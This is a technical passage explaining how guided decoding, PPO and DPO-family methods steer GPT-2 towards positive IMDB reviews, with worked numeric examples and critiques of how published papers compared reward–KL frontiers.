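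Guided decoding amplifies errors in the value function exponentially, so a value that is too high by ε makes the token's weight too high by a factor of exp(ε/β). Suppose the value function overrates a nonsense token by 10 points of log odds, and the reference policy picks that token once in a million times. At β = 2, the token's probability rises to about 0.015%, which is still harmless. At β = 1, it rises to about 2%, which gives the token roughly a two-in-three chance of appearing somewhere in a 48-token review. A few errors this large are likely in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. Adjusting only the 10 most likely tokens, as CriticControl does, protects against most of them.

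Strong guidance also causes errors. A value function trained on the reference policy's texts is unreliable on prefixes that the policy would rarely write, and these become common as guidance gets stronger. One odd token makes the next prediction less reliable, which can lead to another odd token. PITA reduces this problem by training in rounds. Each round after the first trains on prefixes generated by the previous round's guided policy.

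A flawed value function may also cause repetition. It may keep raising its prediction with each additional "wonderful", so the guided model keeps writing the word. Under the ideal rule, guidance fades once nearly every ending will be favourable, because G is then about the same for all candidate tokens and the reference probabilities hardly change.

If the model can end its text at any point, guidance can also produce very short or empty continuations. Suppose that after a hostile prompt, 95% of continuations score −3 and the rest score +3, while stopping at once scores 0. The reference policy stops here with probability 0.1%. The expected reward of continuing is −2.7, so at β = 0.5, guidance with V raises the probability of stopping to 18%. Guidance with G lowers it to 0.005%, because a favourable ending is still possible and later steps can steer towards it. Guidance with V can therefore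 produce an empty review even when V predicts the average reward perfectly.

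## Training with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model's weights to raise the reward. The model writes continuations and learns from their scores. After training, it can write favourable reviews without the classifier or a value function.

### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts, 256 of them in Hugging Face's example. The current model writes a continuation for each prompt, and the program stores the probability of every token. A frozen copy of the reference policy computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the classifier scores the finished text. The program then calculates the penalised reward:

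R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The objective J is the average of R over prompts and continuations. Suppose the prompt is "This film is", the model generates the four tokens "a joy to watch", the log odds are 3.0, and β is 0.2.

| Token | Current model | Reference policy | Log ratio | Reward at this token | Value before it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 25% | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.5 | 1.96 |
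| joy | 8% | 1% | 2.08 | −0.42 | 0.7 | 1.89 |
| to | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| watch | 60% | 75% | −0.22 | 3.04 | 2.7 | 0.34 |

The log ratios add up to 2.04, so the penalty is 0.41 and the penalised reward is 2.59. The program subtracts the penalty token by token and adds the classifier's score at the last token. "Watch" gets a small bonus because it is less likely under the current model than under the reference policy.

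The values come from a value head, an extra output layer that predicts the future penalised reward. It resembles the value functions in guided decoding, but it predicts for the current model instead of the reference policy, so it must be updated as the model changes. Hugging Face attaches this layer to the model being trained, while Ramamurthy and colleagues use a separate copy of GPT-2 to predict the values.

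The advantage measures how much better a token turned out than the value head expected. The calculation starts with the one-step surprise δ, which is the reward at the token plus the change in value. For "joy", this is −0.42 + 2.6 − 0.7, or 1.48. Generalized advantage estimation then adds the later surprises with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The table uses λ = 0.95, as both implementations do. Nearly all the credit for "a" comes from the "joy" that followed. With λ = 0, "a" would get only 0.16, which is fairer here but depends entirely on the accuracy of the value head.

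Finally, the program updates the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all tokens in the batch:

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

The ratio is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the batch. The advantage of "joy" is positive, so the update raises its probability from 8% until the ratio reaches 1.2, at 9.6%. Beyond that point, this token gives the model no further incentive to raise the ratio. Updates for other tokens can still push it past the limit, because all tokens share the same weights. If every batch stopped at the limit, raising "joy" from its original 1% to 8% would take 12 batches. The clip limits only how far the model moves in one batch, so training also uses β to limit the model's final distance from the reference policy.

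The program usually makes four or five passes over a batch before discarding it. It also trains the value head to predict the rewards the batch received. RLOO, which Amini and colleagues used in their gradient experiment, needs no value head because it compares each continuation's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt.

### A fixed β or a target KL

Researchers can trace PPO's frontier by running it at several fixed values of β. Each run has a known objective and optimal policy, but Ziegler and colleagues found that the final KL varies between random seeds, which makes it hard to predict.

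One likely reason is that J is nearly flat around its maximum. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, the best possible gain at a given KL is 3 · √(2 · KL). With β = 0.87, the best policy then has a KL of 6 nats.

| KL (nats) | Reward gain | Gain minus β · KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.49 | 5.02 |
| 6 | 10.39 | 5.20 |
| 8 | 12.00 | 5.07 |

Policies with a KL of 4 and 8 nats both come within 4% of the best objective, so small random differences in sampling can determine a run's final KL. Runs that stop before converging vary even more, because some models find rewarding phrases sooner than others.

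The alternative is to choose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues used is

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + K · e_t), with K = 0.1

With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The formula clips it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. With a measured KL of 7, β falls by 1.25%. Because β rises by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

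This slow adjustment matters in short runs. Hugging Face's TRL library sets K to the batch size divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. A batch of 1,024 gives K ≈ 0.1, the value from 2019, but the example's batch of 256 gives 0.026. Over the example's 79 batches, the controller can raise β by at most half, from 0.2 to 0.3. Hugging Face notes that the model has probably not reached the target of 6 nats and suggests longer training or a higher initial coefficient. A higher initial coefficient makes sense only if the KL was above the target.

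A frontier plot should therefore show each model's measured KL, not its target. Target KL values still make it easier to spread points evenly along the curve, and they can be used even when the reward's scale is unknown.

### PPO and NLPO on film reviews

The RL4LMs paper compared PPO with a variant called natural language policy optimization (NLPO). NLPO keeps an older copy of the model and, at each position during training, lets the model pick only from the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the older copy's probability. Ramamurthy and colleagues expected this to make training more stable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains so many bad choices.

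The automatic scores below are averages over five seeds. The runs with a KL penalty used a target of 0.1 nats per token. Three people rated each of 100 continuations per method.

| Method | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Human rating, sentiment | Human rating, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Supervised training on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
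| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 4.41 | 3.16 |
| Original human text | | | 3.01 | 4.13 |

Removing the penalty had a much larger effect than switching algorithms. It raised PPO's human sentiment rating by 0.78 points and lowered its coherence rating by 0.30. Even with the penalty, PPO's text was 0.67 points less coherent than the original reviews, but untrained GPT-2 already had most of that gap.

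These results don't support the paper's claim that NLPO is the better algorithm. Human ratings did not differ significantly between PPO and NLPO, with or without the penalty. After supervised training, raters scored NLPO 0.09 points higher on sentiment, with a reported p-value of 0.035, but the classifier scored PPO slightly higher. The p-values are also hard to reconcile. Each method received the same number of ratings, yet a sentiment difference of 0.06 between two methods has a p-value of 0.001, while a difference of 0.15 between two others has a p-value of 0.591.

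These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Using a similar setup, Chang, Brantley and colleagues later reached a sentiment score of 0.97 with PPO, at a perplexity of 44.9, in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), so 0.60 was far from the highest score PPO could reach. They started from a supervised model, trained for twice as many steps, fixed β at 0.001, and added a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to texts from the dataset. But this term changes the objective, so the optimal tilted policy is no longer the solution, and the paper reports no KL for its film-review models.

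A score of 0.97 also leaves little room for other methods to do better. Chang and colleagues tested four algorithms that use a second language model to help the learner, and none scored higher than plain PPO on sentiment.

They also report two perplexity scores. The main one measures how well the trained model predicts real reviews. Its value for GPT-2 before PPO is 32.6, so Ramamurthy and colleagues probably measured the same thing. A model that stops writing hostile reviews scores worse on this measure even if its own text is flawless, because many real reviews are hostile. The other score measures how predictable the model's own text is to another language model, and it fell from 5.6 for GPT-2 to 3.2 after PPO. Lower values usually count as better, but repeating stock phrases also lowers them.

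### Why PPO curves differ

PPO curves for the same task can differ a lot even when the runs are meant to maximise the same objective. The settings below come from four experiments. The last two papers count training in steps without defining the term, so the token counts assume that one step is one generated token.

| Work | Batch | Total training text | Learning rate | KL control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
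| Ziegler and colleagues | 1,024 continuations | 2 million continuations | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | fixed β or target KL |
| Hugging Face | 256 continuations | about 20,000 continuations | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | target of 6 nats |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | 1,280 tokens | 64,000 tokens, or about 1,300 continuations | 10⁻⁶ | targets of 0.02 to 0.1 nats per token |
| Chang and colleagues | 1,280 tokens | 128,000 tokens, or about 2,700 continuations | 10⁻⁶ | fixed β of 0.001 |

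On that assumption, training length alone differs by a factor of about 1,500. Ziegler and colleagues found that even 2 million continuations left PPO well below the optimum, so a run with 1,300 is weak evidence of the algorithm's limits. Ramamurthy and colleagues started β at 0.1. If rewards were close to 0 or 1, the optimal policy at that β would make almost every continuation positive. Their score of 0.60 is therefore probably due more to limited training than to the KL penalty.

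In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues ran two different implementations of PPO on the classifier's reward. For the tuned version, they normalised the rewards and used 1,024 samples per step. For the off-the-shelf version, they cite the TRLX library in the main text but name TRL in the appendix, so it isn't certain which library's defaults they used.

Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 continuations halves the standard error of the average reward and makes the gradient less noisy in the same way. A larger batch also makes the controller in TRL faster, as the horizon calculation shows.

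Reward normalisation can change the objective even when β stays fixed. If the program divides each batch's rewards by their standard deviation, and that is 2.5, a β of 0.2 has the same effect as a β of 0.5 on the original scale. Later in training, when most reviews are positive, the standard deviation may fall to 0.5. The same β then acts like 0.1, so the penalty is five times weaker. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this drift by normalising their reward model on texts from the initial model. Hugging Face's example has a different scaling problem because its reward is the raw score for the positive label instead of the log odds. For the sentence ending in "good!!", that score is about half the log odds, so a β of 0.2 acts more like 0.4 would with log odds.

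Another source of variation is the discount factor, which reduces the credit that early tokens get for a reward at the end. Ramamurthy and colleagues give it as 0.95 in their text and 0.99 in their list of settings. At 0.95, the first of 48 tokens gets 9% of the final reward, compared with 62% at 0.99. In their experiment, removing the discount raised PPO's sentiment score from 0.605 to 0.651 but also raised perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0. They prefer the discounted version, but a frontier plot shows undiscounted reward and KL, so discounted training optimises a slightly different objective.

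Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can ruin a PPO run. It changes token probabilities at random, so the ratio in the clipped update can differ from 1 before the weights have changed. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training often diverged with dropout on, and Ziegler and colleagues turned it off.

Replacing the classifier with a learned reward model adds another source of error. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a reward model, starting from GPT-2 large. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave 150,000 labelled pairs, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. PPO then maximised the learned reward, but the plot showed the classifier's reward. A low curve could therefore mean that PPO optimised badly or that the reward model was wrong. The runs in which PPO had direct access to the classifier help to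 tell these explanations apart.

The learned reward also has no fixed scale in this setup. The continuation with the higher classifier score is always labeled as preferred, so the reward model can often reduce its training loss just by increasing the difference between the rewards it assigns to the two continuations. The same β can then produce a different trade-off between reward and KL divergence after one epoch of reward training than after three.

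Rafailov and colleagues also argue that the reward can make PPO unstable. In theory, subtracting β · log Z(x) from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but removes differences between easy and hard prompts that add noise to the gradient. PPO has to learn a substitute for this term with its value head, which can be difficult to train.

### Signs of trouble

A KL estimate that stays below zero usually means that the sampler doesn't match the probabilities used in the penalty. A slightly negative value early in training can be due to chance. At a true KL of 0.01 nats, the average over 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.009, so it will sometimes fall below zero.

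A minimum length can cause persistently negative KL estimates if the sampler blocks the end-of-text token but the program still includes it when computing probabilities. The model can then raise that token's probability to 90% without stopping. Every other token's probability falls to about a tenth of its previous value, which gives each one a log ratio of −2.3. At β = 0.2, this turns the penalty into a bonus of 0.46 per token, or 4.6 points over ten tokens, even though the text hasn't changed. Hugging Face's example turns off the minimum length, top-k and a similar filter called top-p. Ramamurthy and colleagues used top-k and a minimum of 48 tokens, so anyone repeating their experiment should check that the probabilities account for both.

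Collapsing entropy means that the model has stopped sampling alternatives. Some loss is expected. If half the reviews were positive and they were as varied as the negative ones, dropping the negative half would reduce the entropy of a whole text by 0.69 nats. A much larger fall suggests that the model is repeating a few phrases. In the RL4LMs experiments, PPO without a KL penalty reduced the number of two-word sequences that appeared only once in all the generated text from about 47,600 to 31,200. The models wrote lines such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the prompt. Once nearly all samples earn the same reward, the advantages shrink towards zero and the model learns little from them.

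Hugging Face's code takes the second number in the classifier's output as the positive score. With a classifier that lists the positive label first, PPO would train the model toward negative sentiment, and the logged reward would still rise. The error is also hard to notice from the KL, because a model can learn to write fluent, hostile reviews while staying near the reference policy.

If a software update sorted the labels by score instead, the second number would always be the lower score, such as −2.29 for "this movie was really good!!" and −2.73 for "this movie was really bad!!". The highest reward would then go to text that the classifier can't confidently label as positive or negative. Looking up scores by label name avoids both errors. Printing the rewards for one clearly positive and one clearly negative review before training is a quick check.

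## Training with DPO and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts in which the better one is labeled. The model generates no text during training, and there is no value head or separate reward model. On the IMDB task, the sentiment classifier labels the pairs.

### From scores to pairs

Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on the same 150,000 pairs as PPO's reward model. Each of 25,000 review openings has four continuations, which form six pairs. In every pair, the text with the higher classifier score counts as preferred, however small the difference.

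The six pairs amount to a ranking of the four texts. The best text wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, the third wins one and loses two, and the worst loses all three. All pairs have equal weight when training begins, so the net push on the texts is initially proportional to +3, +1, −1 and −3, whatever their scores. Even if all four continuations criticize the film, the least negative one gets the +3.

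Many of the pairs contain two positive texts or two negative ones, about 75,000 if half of the continuations are positive regardless of the prompt. A pair of positive texts trains the model to prefer the more positive one. This may help explain why DPO models often end up with a KL divergence far above the 0.69 nats that positive sentiment alone should need.

### The loss for one pair

The DPO loss comes from reading the formula for the optimal tilted policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

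r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, the earlier σ(gap) rule for noisy labels, puts the chance that text y_w beats text y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both texts continue the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. DPO then puts the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt and adjusts it to make the observed labels as likely as possible:

m = β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

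loss = −log σ(m)

Here y_w is the preferred text, y_l is the rejected one, and m is the margin between them. Suppose the prompt is "This film is", the preferred continuation is "a joy to watch", the rejected one is "a waste of time", and β is 0.1.

| Stage | Log ratio, preferred | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
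| Later | +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Later, another possibility | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Much later | +5 | −25 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each update raises the log probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, by an amount proportional to β · σ(−m). The weight in the last column shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, so well-separated pairs have little further effect.

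The second and third rows have the same loss, although both texts in the third row are less likely than under the reference policy. The probability they lost must have gone to other texts, which may not appear anywhere in the training data. DPO never samples from the model during training, so it doesn't directly check what those texts are.

### Labels without noise

DPO's derivation assumes that the text with the lower reward sometimes wins a comparison. If the reward is the log odds of positive sentiment, then under the Bradley–Terry model a text with a 0.51 probability of being positive beats one at 0.50 in only 51% of comparisons, while a text at 0.99 beats one at 0.01 in 99.99%. The margin that minimises the expected loss would be 0.04 for the first pair and 9.19 for the second, so DPO would learn the size of each reward gap from how often the lower-reward text wins.

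The preferred continuation in each pair is always the one the classifier scored higher. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the policy's margin between the two continuations grows, reaching zero only at an infinite margin. A pair scored 0.51 against 0.50 therefore counts exactly as much as one scored 0.99 against 0.01.

This also changes the meaning of β. In PPO, β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. DPO doesn't train on the rewards, so their scale can be recovered only from noise in the labels, and these labels have none. In DPO, β therefore only sets how log-ratio differences convert into margins. A margin of 3 requires a log-ratio difference of 60 nats at β = 0.05, 30 nats at β = 0.1, 3 nats at β = 1 and 0.6 nats at β = 5.

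A larger β tends to keep the model closer to the reference policy, so researchers can vary β to trace the frontier between reward and KL. But the final KL also depends on the learning rate, the number of preference pairs and when training stops. A DPO run and a PPO run that both use β = 0.1 have different target policies, and only their measured KL provides a common scale for comparing them.

### The 2023 frontier experiment

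The table lists the methods compared on the DPO paper's reward-KL frontier. Rafailov and colleagues use "PPO-GT" (GT for "ground truth") to mean PPO with direct access to the classifier.

| Method | Learns from | Setting varied between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 |
| PPO | A reward model trained on the pairs | Target KL of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats |
| PPO-GT, off-the-shelf and tuned versions | The classifier | Target KL of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats |
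| Unlikelihood | Pairs | Coefficient α of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
| Preferred-FT | Preferred texts only | Random seed |

If each listed value and version had one run, two of the 22 runs would be left for Preferred-FT. The researchers report that DPO had the highest reward at every KL, by a wide margin, and that its trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's, even when PPO could use the true classifier.

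Two of the baselines were unlikely to compete with DPO. One of them, unlikelihood training, also raises the log probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones, but it lacks DPO's weight, which shrinks as the model separates the two texts in a pair. It can therefore keep lowering the probability of rejected texts indefinitely. On summarisation, it produced text that repeated the word "when" over and over.

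Preferred-FT is ordinary supervised training on the winners. Across the six pairs, the best of the four texts wins three times, the second-best twice and the third-best once, the same proportions as best-of-2 sampling. A model that imitated these winners perfectly would match best-of-2, with a KL of at most 0.19 nats and a win rate of about 67%. Running Preferred-FT with other seeds can't extend its frontier much.

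DPO's win over PPO-GT is more surprising, because DPO used only labels showing which text in a pair scored higher, while PPO-GT used the score itself. Better information about the reward can't explain the result, so the cause has to be the optimisation or the way the experiment sampled the frontier.

The choice of KL targets probably contributed. PPO's lowest target was 3 nats, well above the KL at which most reviews can already be positive. If the controller worked as intended, any PPO points at lower KL came mainly from models partway through training. DPO's runs with β = 1 and β = 5 could settle close to the reference policy. The figure may therefore compare finished DPO models with unfinished PPO models at low KL.

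A checkpoint every 100 steps also covers different amounts of data for the two methods. With the paper's default batch of 64 pairs, 100 DPO steps cover 6,400 pairs, and one pass over the data takes about 2,340 steps. The tuned PPO used 1,024 samples per step, so it would generate about 102,000 new continuations in 100 steps, slightly more than the whole DPO dataset contains. DPO therefore gets more closely spaced checkpoints early in training, which give it more chances to place a point on the frontier. Using less data per step counts in favour of DPO's efficiency, but the difference in spacing makes the shapes of the two curves harder to compare.

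Best-of-n was probably not in the figure. The paper lists it among its general baselines, but the sweep for the sentiment experiment includes no values of n, and the appendix varies n only for dialogue and summarisation. The claim that DPO has the highest reward at all KL values therefore probably doesn't cover best-of-n, which is often close to the best attainable frontier. The description also includes no estimate of the optimal curve, so the experiment can't show how much DPO could still have improved.

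### Giving clear differences more weight

Several later methods change the loss to make up for something that the pairs or the margin leave out. The simplest omission to repair is the size of the score gap. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the margin:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α · log( reward gap )

The method, ODPO, reduces to ordinary DPO when α is 0. The film review experiment set α to 1 and used an unusual reward, which was the classifier's probability that a text is positive, plus 1 if the text was classified as positive. The reward therefore jumps by 1 at the classification boundary.

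On this task, the offset mainly makes the loss more lenient, rather than demanding a larger margin when the gap is large, because the logarithm is negative for any gap below 1. Two texts of the same class have a gap of at most 0.5, so all such pairs lose influence. With α = 1, a pair's weight at the start of training is gap/(1 + gap).

| Positive probabilities | Reward gap | Offset | Starting weight in DPO | Starting weight in ODPO |
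|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.94 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

ODPO thus nearly ignores comparisons between two favourable or two hostile reviews, which make up a large part of the DPO paper's dataset. Two reviews with similar scores on opposite sides of the boundary between favourable and hostile still count almost as much as a clear difference. The loss still approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit, so the offset doesn't restore the meaning of β.

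The test used GPT-2 large with a DistilBERT classifier, two continuations per prompt, and datasets of 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. The researchers trained models with both methods at 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5 and sampled from each model twice, which gave 28 points per method. They then calculated each method's share of the Pareto front.

| Pairs in the dataset | Share of the Pareto front from ODPO |
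|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% |
| 7,500 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

These shares favour ODPO, but they don't measure the distance between the curves, and a front with few points can give a lopsided percentage by chance. The two samples from each model also come from the same training run, so the experiment provides little evidence about variation between runs.

All three forms of offset that Amini and colleagues tried did better overall than DPO, but the form affected the result. With 5,000 pairs, using the logarithm of the gap raised the average positive probability to about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 nats, while using the plain gap required about 1 nat to reach the same probability. If half of the reference policy's reviews were positive, and every review were clearly positive or clearly negative, the lowest possible KL for 80% positive reviews would be 0.19 nats. In a separate test with 7,500 pairs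 and β fixed at 0.5, higher values of α tended to increase both reward and KL, so the effects of α and β partly overlap.

KL increased about tenfold when the dataset grew from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs, although the range of β stayed the same. This supports the argument about noise-free labels, because if β determined the final KL, a third more data would not be expected to change it that much. Alternatively, the models trained on the smaller dataset may not have converged.

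### Choosing which pairs to label

Down-weighting near-ties seems wasteful if each label costs money. Han and colleagues' 2026 study of labelling rules addresses this problem with only 175 comparisons. With so few, the choice of pairs can matter as much as the loss.

The best choice depends on how the labels arise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about a reward gap is q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the better text wins. This is 0.25 when the two texts are evenly matched and about 0.01 when q is 99%. Labels are therefore most informative for near-ties and add little when one text is clearly better.

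When labels are noise-free, one label settles the order of any two texts, even a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50, but that order reflects a difference of only 0.01 in reward. A rule that selects close pairs could therefore work well with human labels and poorly with noise-free classifier labels. The IMDB test can simulate both noisy and noise-free labels, since a program can pick each winner at random, with probabilities based on the classifier's scores, instead of always picking the higher-scoring text.

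### What the margin leaves open

The worked example showed that the DPO loss is the same for log ratios of +1 and −4 as for log ratios of −5 and −10. Cal-DPO, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two squared penalties that differ between these pairs. One pulls the log ratio of the preferred text towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls that of the rejected text towards −1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the targets are +5 and −5, so the penalties add up to 17 for the first pair and 125 for the second.

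The penalties also give training a finite target, which ordinary DPO lacks when labels are noise-free, but the target is the same for every pair, however much the two scores differ. For film reviews, the Cal-DPO paper reports perplexity instead of a reward–KL frontier, so the result doesn't show whether calibration yields more reward per nat of KL divergence.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced in 2023, is also meant to keep DPO from fitting its labels too closely. Amini and colleagues describe it as replacing an unbounded function of the preference probability with a bounded one.

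In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO and measured its divergence from the reference policy on preferred and rejected texts. At each position of a text, they computed the next-token KL from the reference policy to the trained model, then summed the values. On IMDB, this sum grew much faster during training for rejected texts than for preferred ones. They conclude that DPO controls divergence poorly on rejected texts, and suspect that this reduces the variety and quality of the model's output.

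Their measure is KL(π_ref ‖ π), computed on fixed texts from the dataset, whereas a frontier plot uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), computed on samples from the trained model. A model might change its predictions a great deal in the middle of a hostile review that it would now almost never write. Such changes would greatly increase their measure but barely affect the KL on the frontier plot.

The proposed remedy, TDPO, includes the measure in the loss:

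loss = −log σ(m − δ), with δ = β · [ D(y_l) − D(y_w) ]

D(y) is the sum of next-token divergences along text y. If the margin m is 0.5, β is 0.1, and D is 4 nats for the rejected text and 2 nats for the preferred one, then δ is 0.2 and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.55. Training can reduce the loss by widening the margin, by bringing the two divergences closer together or, less desirably, by increasing the divergence on the preferred text. Zeng and colleagues analyse the gradient of this first version and then modify the loss.

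The term comes from applying the KL penalty at every token, using the same simplification as guided decoding with the value function V. The ideal policy for this objective is therefore not always the optimal tilted policy.

Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances reward and KL better than DPO on the sentiment task. If so, its benefit must outweigh the harm from that simplification, perhaps because training runs in practice end too far from either optimum for the difference between the optima to matter.

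### The direction of the fit

DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a real model may be unable to represent it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that the two methods then approximate it differently. PPO maximises J, which is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt), as the derivation of the optimal policy showed. They prove that a general form of DPO instead minimises the forward KL, KL(π_opt ‖ π).

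A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the optimal policy writes "great fun" half of the time and "deeply moving" the other half, but the model has to choose its two words independently. Minimising the forward KL makes all four combinations equally likely, so half of the output is "great moving" or "deeply fun". Minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt) makes the model write only "great fun" or only "deeply moving", so the text is always good but has half the variety.

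GPT-2 doesn't choose words independently, so the effect should be much smaller in practice. The proof also covers an unusual version of DPO that compares K continuations at once, weights them by their actual rewards, and becomes exact only as K grows without limit. Ordinary DPO compares two continuations using a noise-free label, and the optimal tilted policy isn't the target for such labels.

EXO reverses the direction of the KL divergence that DPO minimises. For each pair with margin m, it treats σ(m) as the model's probability that the preferred text wins and minimises the KL from this prediction to a slightly softened label, 99.9% against 0.1%. The softening gives the margin a finite target of ln 999, or about 6.9. EXO also corrects badly misranked pairs much less strongly than DPO does. At a margin of −5, the DPO loss pushes on the margin with a weight of 0.99, while the EXO weight is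 only 0.08, less than a twentieth of its value at a margin of zero.

The film-review test used GPT-2 large, log odds from a classifier trained on IMDB, and continuations of up to 512 tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Each point on the frontier was a checkpoint, scored on four continuations for each of 512 prompts. DPO and EXO used β = 0.1 in the pair setting, so the curves seem to show models at different stages of training rather than at different values of β. The researchers also tested versions that learn from a reward model with K = 4 or 8 continuations per prompt, and ran 15 trials to find good settings for PPO.

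Ji and colleagues report that EXO had the highest reward at equal KL among the methods they trained, both with preference pairs and with a reward model. DPO improved going from pairs to four scored continuations but got worse with eight, while EXO's curve seemed to converge. They interpret the decline as a sign of forward-KL fitting, since extra continuations bring DPO closer to the case in their proof. However, the decline comes from a single comparison between four and eight continuations, and a different learning rate or β might have removed it.

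They also compared the trained models with an estimate of the optimal policy. For a single prompt, they drew 256 continuations from the reference policy and calculated how much each policy would reweight them. EXO followed the optimal weights closely for continuations that the reference policy already found likely, while DPO gave too much weight to unlikely ones. Plots for ten other test prompts looked similar. This is more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism than the reward-KL frontier, although it covers few prompts.

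Zeng and colleagues suggest that DPO's KL constraint concentrates the model on a few kinds of text, whereas Ji and colleagues find that DPO spreads probability too widely. These seemingly opposite complaints concern different divergences. Zeng's group means the penalty on distance from the reference policy, and Ji's group means the mismatch with the optimal policy. Both problems could occur in one model, but a frontier plot alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them, because either would lower the curve.

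Ji and colleagues also note that PPO divides the reward by β, while DPO multiplies the model's log ratios by it. With unlimited capacity, any split of β between the two places would lead to the same policy. But the split had some effect on their dialogue task, which is one more reason not to compare the two methods at equal β.

### A loss found by search

DiscoPOP dispensed with derivations. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose loss functions as code, trained a model with each one, and fed the benchmark results back into the next proposal. The best-known result of the search blends the DPO loss with an exponential:

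loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−m)) + s · e^(−m), with s = σ(m/0.05)

The blend switches from the first term to the second within a few tenths of m = 0, which creates a small bump in the loss. The loss rises from 0.79 at a margin of −0.12 to 0.85 at zero and 0.88 at 0.07, then falls. Every pair starts at zero, so the first updates lower its margin instead of raising it. A pair can settle at a slightly negative margin if nothing else moves it.

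This could be useful with human labels, because the model would stop fitting close pairs whose labels may be wrong, but a classifier's noise-free labels include no wrong ones to ignore. The search also used only one β, 0.05, and the researchers report that training struggles to converge when β is 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. That limits the loss's usefulness for a frontier plot, which requires varying β.

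## Deciding which method has the better frontier

To say that one method's reward–KL frontier is higher than another's, a researcher needs comparable points from both, and enough of them to rule out chance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, reference policy, classifier, continuation length and sampling settings before training anything, and use them for every method.
2. Run short trials to find settings that bring each method to roughly the same KL values, for instance 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 nats.
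3. Train at each setting with at least three random seeds.
4. Plot the final model of every run, with error bars for both reward and KL.
5. Compare the rewards at matched KL, and only where both methods have points on either side.

The trials in step 2 are necessary because evenly spread settings don't give evenly spread KL values. In the experiment on variational best-of-n, Amini and colleagues trained PPO with 16 values of β between 0.005 and 5. Suppose half of the reference policy's reviews are positive, and the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 otherwise. The best policies for the five values from 1 to 5 would then have a KL of at most 0.11 nats, and those for the seven values from 0.005 to 0.1 would all have a KL of about 0.69 nats. Only the other four values would give a KL in between, where most of the gain in reward occurs. Real classifier scores vary more than this, which would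 spread the points out somewhat.

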